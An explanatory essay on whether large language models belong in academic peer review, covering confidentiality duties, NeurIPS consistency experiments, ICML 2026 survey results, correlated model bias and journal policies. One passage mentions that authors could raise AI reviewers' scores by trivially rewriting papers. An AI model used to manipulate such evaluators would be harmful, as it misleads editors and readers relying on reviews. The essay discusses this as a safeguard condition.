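# Should AI Be Kept Out of Peer Review? Confidentiality, Bias and the Cost of Failure

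## How manuscripts are reviewed and what an LLM can be asked to do

In peer review, independent researchers judge a manuscript before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. Reviewers usually work in the authors' field and are seldom paid. Graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the work, as Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many reviewers have used large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer written instructions, for help. Some journals and conferences forbid this, some allow some uses, and a few now supply LLM-generated reviews themselves.

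Most of the evidence comes from computer science, where conferences matter more than in other fields. A computer science conference paper is usually the final publication, whereas in most sciences a conference talk announces work that a journal will publish later. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, point out that many computer science conferences review full papers rather than abstracts, and that researchers often rate these conferences as highly as journals or higher. Three large machine learning conferences come up repeatedly: ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

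### One manuscript, from submission to decision

NeurIPS 2021 makes a good example because its chairs described the process in detail. Authors had to upload their papers by May 28, 2021, with their names removed. Reviewing was double-blind, meaning that reviewers did not know who wrote a paper and authors did not know who reviewed it. This is meant to make reviewers judge the work and ignore the author's name or university. The handbook still requires anonymity (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors must cite their own earlier papers as if someone else had written them, and the chairs "desk reject" any paper that breaks anonymity, which means they reject it without sending it to review.

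An area chair, a more senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, then recommended reviewers. Conflict-of-interest rules keep out the authors' recent co-authors, former supervisors and colleagues from the same institution. Each reviewer read the paper, wrote a report and gave a score. Nearly every paper received at least three reports, which the authors saw on August 3 and had a week to answer. The reviewers then discussed the paper with each other and the area chair, who summarized the arguments and recommended a decision. Senior area chairs compared borderline cases, the program chairs made the final decisions, and authors learned the result on September 28. The conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions, about one in four, and NeurIPS accepted nearly the same share in 2025.

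Many papers never reach a decision. Of the 19,525 valid submissions ICLR (2026) counted that year, chairs desk-rejected 779 and authors withdrew 5,042.

At a journal, an editor does the area chair's job, but without a fixed calendar. The editor invites reviewers, many of whom decline, and then accepts the manuscript, rejects it or asks for a revision, which may go back to the same reviewers. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, cites a study of five Elsevier journals where reviewers accepted 43.6% of invitations in 2010 and 30.9% in 2017. The paper also reports median times from submission to publication in biomedicine ranging from 70 to 558 days.

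In both settings, reviewers answer two questions, which the ICLR chairs call correctness (does convincing evidence support the main claims?) and significance (is the finding new, unexpected and important?). The chairs regard correctness as mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work, and significance as entirely subjective.

### Why reviewers owe confidentiality

A manuscript under review is normally unpublished, and the people best placed to judge it are often working on the same problem. Reviewers therefore often see a competitor's ideas, code and results months before anyone else does, and authors have little protection apart from the reviewers' promise of confidentiality. At NeurIPS, reviewers and chairs must keep everything about a submission confidential, and they may not use its ideas or results in their own work until the material is public and the author has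 given permission. Reviewers may not share the PDF with a colleague who hasn't been formally invited to help. The current handbook also bans sharing submissions with "any unsanctioned LLMs".

Confidentiality can also keep a rejection private. In 2021 NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers but kept those of rejected papers private unless the authors chose otherwise, so a team could revise and submit elsewhere without a public record of the rejection. ICLR holds its discussion in public, and at the end even rejected papers become public with the authors' names attached. A leak from an ICLR reviewer therefore harms authors less than a leak from a journal reviewer, because a journal manuscript may be unknown outside the review process.

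### What hangs on the result

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that one acceptance at a top AI conference can change someone's career. ICLR's chairs similarly say that institutions use publication to allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power because the true impact of research may take years to show. Delay can also do harm, since a student may need the publication to graduate.

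Review decisions also affect people who will never read the paper. Other researchers build on accepted results, and officials and companies treat acceptance as a sign of credibility when they cannot assess the work themselves. In medicine, a published trial can change what doctors prescribe, so a flaw that reviewers miss can harm patients.

### The load

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Submissions to the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) rose from about 15,000 to more than 30,000 in a single year, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). Its organizers had to assemble a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous year's. ICLR has grown fastest. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) counts 4,833 reviewed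 papers in 2023 and 40,458 for the 2027 conference, whose reviews came in this autumn. By early November those papers had received 125,048 reviews. At three hours per review, the paper's working assumption, that is 188 years of full-time work for the first round at one conference.

The supply of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. Conferences now require authors to serve as "reciprocal" reviewers, but at ICLR 2026 about a fifth of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICML's 17,310 main-track reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews in 2026, an average of more than five each. For 2027, ICLR has capped submissions at 20 per author and limited newcomers to one paper if none of the paper's authors qualifies as a reviewer. The newcomer rule may not help much, since a simulation in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) found that it would save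 only about 4% of reviewing hours.

It is unclear how much of the rapid growth in submissions is due to AI. ICLR's chairs say that much of the growth came before AI tools could do a substantive share of research, but that these tools now let people produce passable-looking papers they cannot verify.

### How noisy human review is

Only two experiments, both at NeurIPS, have directly measured how much a conference decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes it. They copied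 10% of the papers and split each paper's reviewers and area chairs at random between the two copies. They did not tell the committees, and the authors heard about it only just before the reviews came out.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had accepted at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
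| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 50.6% |
| The same share if both had accepted at random | about 75% | about 77% |

So about half of the accepted papers got in partly by chance. By the random baseline in the table, a second committee that accepted 22.7% of papers at random would have rejected 77% of the first committee's choices. Real reviewers did clearly better than that, but they were still far from agreement. Some of the split decisions were close calls. Area chairs could mark a paper as one that might move up or down, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these near-misses as agreement, the rate of inconsistent decisions in 2021 fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. Agreement was very low on the top papers, with the two committees choosing 29 and 25 for special presentations and only three in common.

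Cortes and Lawrence traced the noise to the reviewers' scores. They modelled each score as the sum of a quality that all the paper's reviewers see, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's private opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they removed the harshness term, shared quality accounted for about half of the remaining variance, 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), and private opinion accounted for the other half.

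Cortes and Lawrence argue that when errors are inevitable, some variation between committees may keep one type of paper from losing every time. More agreement would not always be better, since two committees that both accepted papers by counting the references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. They also looked up citations seven years later and found that review scores had no significant relation to citations among accepted papers, but did among rejected ones. This suggests that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at picking out the strongest.

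It is harder to say whether growth has made things worse, because nobody has repeated the experiment since 2021. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used ICLR's public scores to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. In simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, a fresh set of reviewers would accept again 56% of the 2023 list but only 47% of the 2027 list, compared with 32% if papers were picked at random. The results differ partly because Huang used final scores, after reviewers had seen one another's opinions, while Arbuzov and colleagues used first-round scores. Discussion brings scores within a committee closer together, but it did little to bring the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 closer to each other. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. More than half of the simulated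 decline also came in 2027 alone, when ICLR moved to a coarser rating scale and papers had about three reviews instead of about four. Both results are model estimates and deserve less weight than the two experiments.

Journal review also looks unreliable. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an average agreement between journal reviewers of about 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers planted eight weaknesses in a manuscript. Reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none.

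### What a reviewer can ask a model to do

A reviewer can use an LLM in a few minutes by uploading the manuscript or pasting a passage into a chatbot and typing an instruction, such as a request to explain a proof or to write a review in the conference's format. The model generates its answer a word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. Some products also let the model search the web or run code first. The reviewer can ask follow-up questions and then copies whatever seems useful into the review form. The manuscript goes to a company's servers if the model is hosted, but stays on the reviewer's or institution's own machines if the model is local. In either case, the answer may contain hallucinations, which are false statements or invented sources presented as fact and written as fluently as the rest.

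The possible uses run from trivial to total. ICML 2026 offers a convenient yardstick, because it wrote down two sets of rules. Its "conservative" policy prohibited every use of an LLM, and its "permissive" policy allowed some. In rough order of how much judgement the reviewer hands over, the uses are:

1. Polishing the reviewer's own text. The reviewer has already reached a view and wants better grammar or a kinder tone. The model needs only the draft, although a detailed draft gives away a good deal about the paper. The permissive policy allowed this. It did not address a close relative, the expansion of bullet-point notes into full paragraphs.
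2. Explaining the paper. The reviewer asks what a definition means or why one step follows from another, which usually means uploading the manuscript. The permissive policy allowed this too, provided that the tool did not train on the text and limited how long it kept it.
3. Finding related work. To judge whether a result is new, the reviewer asks which earlier papers tackled the same problem. A description of the topic may be enough. The permissive policy allowed it.
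4. Checking for errors. The model goes through a proof, recomputes a statistic or compares the tables with the text. Neither the allowed nor the forbidden list mentioned this.
5. Drafting criticism. The model lists strengths and weaknesses, proposes questions for the authors or writes the paragraphs. The permissive policy forbade all of it, down to asking for an outline.
6. Scoring. The model rates the paper or recommends acceptance or rejection. This counted as delegating judgement, and the policy forbade it.
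7. Replacing the reviewer. A human may submit the model's review under their own name, which no version of the ICML rules allowed. Or the conference itself may supply the review and label it, as AAAI did for 2026 in addition to human reviews, and as AISTATS's *Call for Papers* (for a conference on AI and statistics) provides for 2027.

In an AI-assisted review, a human uses an LLM for some of the work and takes responsibility for the result. In an AI-generated review, both the judgements and the text come from the model. If the journal or conference supplies and labels an AI-generated review, it is an official AI review. A review goes from assisted to generated somewhere between error-checking and drafting, and a reviewer can cross that line without quite noticing, because a model that explains a paper's main theorem will readily add a judgement, such as that the assumptions look strong.

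"Avoid altogether" rules out all seven uses, but most disputes concern the ones in the middle. People disagree about which of these to allow partly because they have different concerns. Someone concerned mainly with confidentiality will object to asking an LLM to explain the paper, which can expose the whole manuscript, but may not mind light polishing, while someone concerned mainly with independent judgement may accept the explanation but object to having the LLM draft criticism. Conference rules differ too. According to Baumann and colleagues, ICLR 2026 let reviewers use LLMs to write their reviews, while NeurIPS 2025 prohibited LLMs for the core reviewing tasks.

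## The case for keeping LLMs out of review

Under a total ban, reviewers may not even use a model to fix the grammar of a finished review. Few institutions still go that far, and some that did have relaxed their rules.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the most prominent institution that still bans LLMs in review. Its reviewers are outside scientists who judge applications for biomedical research grants, and they have the same duties as manuscript reviewers. An application describes work that nobody has done yet, so leaking one could do more harm than leaking a paper. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), NIH notice NOT-OD-23-149, introduced the ban. It bars reviewers from using LLMs or other generative AI "for analyzing and formulating peer review critiques", and they must sign a confidentiality agreement that includes the ban. The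 only exception is for accessibility technology, which reviewers must disclose to NIH before they use it. NIH (2026) restated the ban in May. Markin (2025) reports that NIFA, the research funder of the US Department of Agriculture, also has a ban.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) compared finance, accounting and economics journals and found only one outright ban, at *Contemporary Accounting Research*, which prohibited any use of LLMs by reviewers as of September 30, 2026. *Science* forbade all use of generative AI in review in September 2025, according to *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* by Hoch (2025), who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS. ISCA, a computer architecture conference, forbids reviewers to use LLMs "to assist in any way whatsoever" in its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*.

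These rules change quickly. ICML (2025) told reviewers that any use of generative AI was "strictly prohibited" and barred them from entering any content from a submission or a review into such a tool. A year later the conference replaced this with its two policies, partly to meet reviewers "where they are", according to ICML's *LLM Policy*. The stricter policy keeps the ban but excuses accidental use through web search and spelling checkers. Elsevier, in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, now lets journal reviewers use AI to improve the language and structure of a report they wrote themselves. IOP Publishing's *Generative AI (including ChatGPT)* similarly lets the physics publisher's reviewers polish or translate their own report if they disclose it, but they may not upload any part of the manuscript or have a model summarize or evaluate it. IOP gives much the same reasons for these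 limits as institutions with a total ban give for theirs.

### The duty of confidence

Confidentiality is the most common reason for a ban. AJMC, a managed-care journal, reported on a 2024 count in which 46 of 100 top medical journals prohibited AI in review. Of those 46, 96% cited confidentiality.

The argument starts from the reviewer's promise of confidentiality. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a hosted model gives it to a company the editor did not choose, which the reviewer had no right to do. On this view, the breach happens when the text leaves the reviewer's computer, even if nobody at the company reads it.

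*Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality* (Lauer, Constant and Wernimont, 2023), written for NIH, describes two imaginary reviewers who use AI in ways the agency forbids. Dr. Hal feeds applications into a platform trained on public biomedical papers and NIH-funded grants, and uses its assessment as a starting point. Dr. Smith, exhausted, gives a public chatbot the main sections of each application and plans to clean up the draft critique it returns. A breach of confidentiality can end a reviewer's service or lead to government-wide debarment, and in severe cases to criminal or civil action.

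A more practical worry is what happens to the text after a reviewer uploads it. NIH objects in its notice that AI tools offer no guarantee of where data goes or who will use it, and NIFA argues that once information gets out this way the agency "loses the ability to protect it from further release". ISCA's organizers add that a draft review indirectly discloses the paper, so even using AI to polish the review can be a breach. They also argue that the requirement for committee members to destroy their copies of submissions would be hard to enforce once a copy is on someone else's servers.

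The confidentiality argument needs ISCA's point about drafts to support a total ban, because most versions of it cover only uploads. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), calls manuscripts "authors' privileged communication" but objects to uploading them only where confidentiality cannot be assured and the authors have not given explicit permission. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* likewise tells reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask first. A broader definition of disclosure would also cover more ordinary behavior. Times Higher Education's *NIH ban on AI in grant review 'lacks technological understanding'* (2023) reports scientists' complaints that NIH's reasoning could also apply to googling a research topic.

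### The judgement of an accountable peer

A second argument, which holds even if nothing leaks, is that authors submit their work expecting someone who knows the field to read it, form a view and answer for that view. Lauer and colleagues write that NIH invites reviewers "specifically for their individual expertise and opinion", so a model's opinion, however good, is not the one NIH asked for. CJAM, a journal hosted at York University in Canada, promises authors evaluation "exclusively through human scholarly judgment".

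Editors are mainly responsible for holding reviewers accountable, since authors usually don't know who reviewed them. An editor can ask a reviewer to explain an objection, discount a careless report or stop inviting that person. None of this works on a chatbot, and it works badly on a reviewer who copied an objection from one and can't defend it when the authors reply. *AI's latest casualty*, a 2026 forum post, argues that review breaks down when nobody can tell whose judgement a report contains. IOP Publishing points out that, legally, the tools cannot take responsibility for what they produce.

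Supporters of a ban argue that reviewers can sign a judgement they did not make themselves. Both ICML 2026 policies made reviewers fully responsible for every word of their reviews, whatever tools they used, but some reviewers' experiences seem to support the argument for a ban. In the survey that Kim and colleagues ran after ICML 2026, one LLM user admitted not feeling like the complete owner of the review, and another said the model had sometimes influenced the final judgement.

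This argument is strong against drafting and scoring but much weaker against polishing, where the reviewer has already made the judgement. Elsevier's policy for book reviewers, *The use of generative AI and AI-assisted technologies in the review process*, also forbids polishing, but on grounds of confidentiality. It applies the point about responsibilities "that can only be attributed to humans" only to the assessment itself.

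### Biases that reviewers would share

Lauer and colleagues also argue that a model is trained only on what people have already published, so it carries their biases, and that relying on it homogenizes "the originality of thought that NIH values". An editor may know that a reviewer dislikes a rival school and can allow for it, but neither the editor nor the reviewer is likely to know how a model is biased.

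The sharper version concerns correlated error, the tendency of several judges to make the same mistake. Journals and conferences use several reviewers partly so that individual errors cancel out. Suppose each of *n* reviewers gives a score with error variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ. The variance of the average score is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging the scores of four reviewers whose errors are independent cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single reviewer's, σ². If all four rely on the same LLM and their errors correlate at 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.625σ², and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Much of the noise in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment came from reviewers' private opinions, and averaging reduces that kind of noise. Replacing it with a shared bias could make reviewers agree more while making decisions worse.

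Baumann and colleagues contrast distributed error with centralized error. They grant that human reviewers are biased and inconsistent, but argue that people with different expertise err in different directions, while models trained on similar data tend to err together. The argument depends on human errors being less correlated than model errors, and humans share prejudices too, such as favoring famous authors. It also depends on how many reviewers use a model and for what. If one reviewer in four asked a model for help with a definition, the correlation between reviewers' errors would barely change.

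### Risks that authors did not choose

A reviewer who uses an LLM saves time, but authors, readers and sometimes patients bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. Hoch also points to risks to the whole system. For example, LLMs could make it easier for paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, to manipulate review.

Human reviewers also make mistakes that harm other people, so a high error rate in LLMs isn't enough to justify keeping them out of review. The argument also has to assume that authors, by submitting, consent to the risk of mistakes by human experts, but not by a tool that someone else chose to use, often without telling them. Consent to LLM use mattered to at least some authors. When ICML asked in 2026, authors required the no-LLM policy for 29.4% of main-track papers, even though any of them who were reviewers then had to follow the same restriction.

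But if the problem is that authors haven't consented, asking them would solve much of it. That supports letting authors choose, as ICML did, more than it supports banning LLMs for everyone. People who later rely on the paper cannot opt in or out, and what matters to them is whether reviewers catch more or fewer errors with an LLM than without one.

### Permitted uses that grow

Someone might accept some uses of LLMs as harmless and still want a total ban, because they expect reviewers to go beyond those uses. A reviewer who is allowed to ask an LLM to explain a paper can easily ask it to criticize the paper too, and nobody else can see whether they do.

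Kim and colleagues asked people whether their preferred policy would change if reviewers did not fully comply. Only 29 of the 723 who answered said it would. Some of the 29 called permitted uses a "slippery slope" and concluded that a complete ban was the only defensible rule, even if some reviewers broke it. One wrote that any permission "will mentally encourage being lazy and doing the full review with an LLM". Others wanted looser rules, because they thought unenforceable restrictions mainly "punish honest reviewers".

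Their worry does match what some users reported. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload, and many were unsure where the line was. Some said that feeling overwhelmed led them to rely on the model more than they had intended. At the same conference, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use, but so did 22.5% of those under the ban. So some reviewers do slide from permitted to forbidden use, but a ban doesn't clearly prevent forbidden use. The argument depends on a total ban being easier to follow than a partial one, and these self-reports don't settle that, because the ban forbade all use and the permissive policy forbade only some.

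### What non-users at ICML 2026 said

About half of the reviewers in the survey, 649 people, said they had not used an LLM, as did 85 area chairs. Most explained why in their own words, and many gave more than one reason.

| Reason for not using an LLM | Reviewers (609 answers) | Area chairs (82 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 61.7% | 30.5% |
| Independent judgement, ownership, responsibility | 22.2% | 23.2% |
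| Distrust of the models' ability | 21.5% | 23.2% |
| No need for one | 12.2% | 30.5% |
| Review is a human duty, whatever the models can do | 11.8% | 22.0% |
| Privacy and confidentiality | a small number | a small number |

Policy ranks first for reviewers largely because 63% of ICML's reviewers worked under the no-LLM rule. Area chairs had no specific guidance, and some avoided LLMs because they weren't sure what was allowed. Their answers may better reflect what people think when they aren't bound by a rule, although only 82 area chairs answered.

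Privacy, the reason most medical journals gave for a ban, hardly came up. This may be because reviewers who followed the rule had no need to explain its purpose, or because machine learning researchers often post their papers online before review. Those who objected on principle mostly talked about duty. One reviewer wanted authors to get what the reviewer would want as an author, which was someone who had read the paper and formed an opinion. Another warned that giving "our human role as scientists" to LLMs would ruin the profession. A few feared that authors would start writing for the models, and some objected to the environmental impact.

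Nearly all the non-users still thought reviewers should be allowed to use LLMs for at least one purpose.

### The narrower claim of Baumann and colleagues

Critics of AI reviewing are not all in favor of a ban. Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews, and they set two conditions that any automation would have to meet:

- Preservation of review diversity. The system must not collapse the range of expert views that peer review brings together.
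- Resistance to gaming. Authors must not be able to raise their scores by trivial changes that leave the science no better.

They argue that current systems fail both conditions, because AI reviews resembled one another more than human reviews did and because automatically rewriting a paper raised its AI scores. The gaming condition is related to the worry about shared error, since an author who learns to please one human reviewer has learned little about the next, while a trick that works on a widely used model may work for every paper it reviews.

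But they say explicitly that they are not asking for an outright ban, in answer to the objection that nobody can enforce rules on AI use. Their concern is the automation of judgements that affect acceptance before anyone has properly evaluated the tools. They think AI help may be appropriate where a human can quickly check the output, as with formatting errors or invented references. They want conferences to test a tool against manipulation, show that it rarely raises false alarms, and publish its instructions and model version before deploying it. They leave open the uses in the middle of the list and call for studies of whether reviewers who see AI suggestions start to think alike.

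Keeping LLMs out of review is not an extreme position among the journals Lu and colleagues surveyed. Lu and colleagues observe that permissive and restrictive journals agree that nobody should trust a model's verdict on a paper, but differ over whether help with drafting is worth the risk to confidentiality.

### What a better model would change

Most of the case for a ban depends on the limitations of today's models. That part would not apply to a model that ran on the reviewer's own machine, made no more mistakes than a careful expert and had no systematic preferences.

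If a reviewer ran the model offline, the text would never leave their machine and the risk of a leak would disappear. Markin notes that some observers expected NIH's ban not to last for this reason. The only confidentiality objection left would be that the reviewer needs permission, which NIH or a journal could give. As written, though, the ban is broader than its rationale. The notice describes the breach as uploading material to "online generative AI tools", but Lauer and colleagues ask for "complete abstention" from AI in analyzing applications, which would cover an offline model too.

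If LLMs made fewer mistakes, the argument from their failures would weaken. The slippery slope argument would also lose most of its force, because it depends on a bad outcome, and the outcome here would be accurate reviews written by a machine. Only someone who thinks a reviewer must be a person would still object to that.

Shared bias is harder to dismiss. Reviewers can all rely on the same source to check correctness without harm, provided it is accurate. But significance has no agreed right answer, as Baumann and colleagues point out, so it isn't clear how anyone could show that a model's judgments of it were unbiased. Applying one reasonable set of preferences to a whole field could still narrow it. Models may also become accurate at some parts of review sooner than others. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 score finance papers, the correctness scores predicted publication in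 top journals, but the originality and significance scores did not. Both models are now old, and publication is an imperfect measure of merit, but the result suggests that a model could be good at checking papers well before it is good at ranking them.

Better models would not weaken the argument for review by an accountable peer. Baumann and colleagues make a similar point about future systems that meet both of their conditions. They say questions of accountability and legitimacy would remain, and handing over the power to shape a field's direction would still be risky. A better model would also not change the minds of the 22% of area chairs who saw review as a human duty. But this argument only forbids reviewers to delegate judgement, so it gives no reason to stop them from using such a model to correct the grammar of a review they have already written.

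## The cases for limited assistance and for official AI reviews

If the objection to LLMs is that reviewers must not delegate their judgement, they could still use a model for everything else, which is the case for limited assistance. Official AI reviews are a separate proposal, in which the journal runs its own model on manuscripts. A journal can do this while forbidding its reviewers to paste the same manuscripts into a chatbot.

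### Checking and judging

Supporters of limited assistance usually separate checks that a human can quickly confirm from assessments of how new or important the work is. If a model flags a cited paper as nonexistent or a table's total as wrong, the reviewer can check. But the reviewer has to know the field to tell whether a model is right that a contribution is small. Econometrica's *Editorial Procedures and Policies* makes a similar distinction about appeals. Authors may have grounds to appeal a rejection if a referee got a clear matter of fact wrong, for example by calling a theorem a trivial consequence of a known result that does not apply. They may not appeal on the importance of the work, which the editors treat as a matter of judgement.

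*AI Should Verify, Not Judge, Scientific Work* (2026), a position paper at ICML, argues for using AI tools mainly to verify claims and against replacing peer review with AI reviewers. The main users would be authors preparing their manuscripts, so that fewer errors reach reviewers. Google has tried something similar. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes a system that looks for flaws in a manuscript and suggests improvements. Authors could use it for free before submitting to ICML or to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. This avoids the confidentiality problem, because authors may show their own work to anyone. But authors can ignore what the tool finds without reviewers knowing.

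*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues against training AI to imitate good reviewers. Human scores come from people with limited time who rely on shortcuts, so a model that predicted those scores perfectly would reproduce the shortcuts. The paper's preferred goal is "truth-coupling", which is how closely a conference's scores follow the scientific truth. In its simple model of reviewing, reviewers mix a few careful checks with many quick judgements based on proxies. Once there are more claims than anyone can check, and real improvements become hard to tell from noise, authors can benefit more from working on the proxies than on the science. Tools that make claims easier to check counter this incentive, unlike tools that imitate reviews.

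Lu and colleagues found that a model's correctness scores were useful but its scores for originality and significance were uninformative, which is some evidence that the line falls in roughly the right place. They tried to close the gap by giving GPT-4o a published guide for referees, which says that most submitted papers are correct and that the decision often depends on importance. The originality and significance scores still did not predict publication, and the overall score no longer did either. They conclude that a ban gives up a useful technical check, but that passing on the model's overall verdict mixes this check with uninformative judgements. The evidence is thin, though, because only 18 of the 276 papers reached a top-three finance journal within two years.

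"Correctness" in that study also covers much more than a reviewer can confirm in a minute. The model had to rate whether the analysis, design, logic and interpretation were scientifically convincing, and experts often disagree about that. "Verify, don't judge" could therefore mean that the model looks for invented references and arithmetic slips. It could also mean, as Lu and colleagues favor, that the model assesses the whole technical side of the paper and a person then verifies what it found. This wider reading is more useful, but it leaves a lot of judgement to the model.

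Even narrow checks can change what researchers do. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that checks stop being neutral diagnostics and become "policy levers" once they are part of review. If a journal's tool flags every paper that doesn't share its data, it will push authors away from research on confidential data, even though each flag is accurate and easy to confirm.

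Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend limited assistance by arguing that critics should judge AI tools against the documented performance of human review instead of a "romanticized ideal". They cite estimates that reviewers worldwide spent well over 100 million hours on reviews in 2020 and that about 10% of reviewers write half of all reviews. Attempts to improve human reviewing have achieved little. Training programs, for example, helped reviewers find slightly more planted errors, but the gain did not last past six months.

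They therefore argue for small pilots instead of uncritical adoption or refusal. A journal would pick one known failure of peer review, match it to a specific task for an LLM, list the objections to that use, and decide in advance which safeguards and measurements would make it acceptable. They describe their own evidence as "low-certainty signals" that justify pilots but do not prove that AI is better. The comparison with human review seems right to me to the extent that a ban also does harm, by letting through errors that a permitted tool would have caught. But a pilot can reveal only the harms that someone thought to measure, and a gradual loss of reviewing skill would be easy to miss.

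*Rejoinder* (2026), a reply in a debate about peer review at ICML, takes the same position, borrowing Professor Meng's phrase that AI should "raise the floor, not set the bar".

### What the rules allow

Most of the rules that permit some AI use set a different limit. Elsevier updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* in June 2026, and the American Astronomical Society's *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing*, for its AAS Journals, date from September. *Ethical Publishing Practice*, from the non-profit publisher PLOS, covers all PLOS journals.

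| | Reviewers may | Reviewers may not | Reviewers must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | Improve the language and structure of their own report, or search for background literature, with private tools only | Enter any part of the manuscript, even into a private tool | The tool and its purpose, except for basic spelling and grammar checks |
| PLOS | Translate or copyedit their own comments if these reveal nothing confidential, find published background information, or get general advice on writing a review | Upload the submission or a summary of it, or use AI to summarize or evaluate it | The tool, how they used it, what it affected and how they checked its output (an FAQ exempts language edits) |
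| American Astronomical Society | Improve the language of the report, or review source code that comes with the paper | Use any LLM that might train on uploads, or have one summarize the paper instead of reading it all | Where and why they used an LLM, with a label on suggestions that came directly from it |

Elsevier defines a "private" tool as one that doesn't keep, share or learn from what users enter. Wiley issued its guidelines in October 2025, according to infoDOCKET's *New Wiley Guidelines Give Researchers Clear Path Forward in Responsible AI Use* (2025). The guidelines ban uploading unpublished manuscripts to AI tools, as Research Information's *Wiley guidelines “give researchers clear path forward” in AI use* also reports. Hoch lists Wiley among the publishers that let reviewers use AI to translate or edit their own comments. Wiley's disclosure examples cover research and writing,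 such as study design and data analysis.

Under the Elsevier and PLOS rules, a reviewer can use a model to polish a paragraph but not to check a proof, because the model would need to see the proof. This is nearly the reverse of "verify, don't judge". Confidentiality explains most of the restriction, although PLOS also requires that AI use not misrepresent the reviewer's own intellectual contribution. The astronomers come closer to "verify, don't judge". They let referees use a model to review source code, and they forbid tools that might train on uploads but do not ban all uploads.

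Some journals avoid the problem by running the check themselves. Lu and colleagues report that *Econometrica* puts conditionally accepted papers through an AI tool that looks for technical and expository problems and does not assess the contribution. Referees must still form their own evaluation. The editors have already decided by then that the paper is important enough, so the tool has little chance to influence that decision. The American Economic Association's *Member Announcement* describes a similar arrangement with Refine, a commercial checking tool, and rules out using it to judge importance or to screen submissions in bulk. But the association also runs Refine on papers that editors are still considering for a revise-and-resubmit, so the results could affect that decision. *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reports that, according to Ben Golub, one of Refine's creators,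 the tool found problems in at least a third of papers that had already passed referees at top journals. Golub has an interest in the tool looking effective, and the figure doesn't show how many of the problems mattered.

Hoch admits that it may look "paradoxical or even hypocritical" for publishers to explore AI while restricting reviewers' use of it. She answers that a journal can run a tool in an environment it controls, where confidential text doesn't end up in training data.

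Reviewer policies on AI depend heavily on the field. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues collected the policies of 111 leading conferences and journals in May 2026 for *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026).

| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | 63 AI conferences | 48 medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibits it | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Allows some uses | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
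| Runs its own AI-assisted reviewing | 1 | 1 |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |

Among the venues that allow some AI uses, the conferences mainly permit language help, while 15 of the 18 medical journals prohibit uploading the manuscript. Fichtl and colleagues link the stricter medical rules to the field's more developed publication ethics, particularly the ICMJE recommendations. This can explain only part of the difference, since ICMJE itself stops short of a ban.

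### Can a model explain a paper without judging it?

Policies differ most on whether reviewers may use AI to help them understand a paper. ICML's permissive policy let reviewers ask a model for this help. PLOS forbids AI summaries of submissions, and IOP Publishing forbids reviewers from using AI to interpret submissions. The astronomers object only when an AI summary replaces reading the paper.

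Even when a model only explains a long paper and doesn't judge it, its summary puts some points first and leaves out some assumptions. The summary may also repeat the authors' account of what is new. A reviewer who starts with it may then read the paper looking for what the summary mentioned, and never check whether an earlier paper already had the result.

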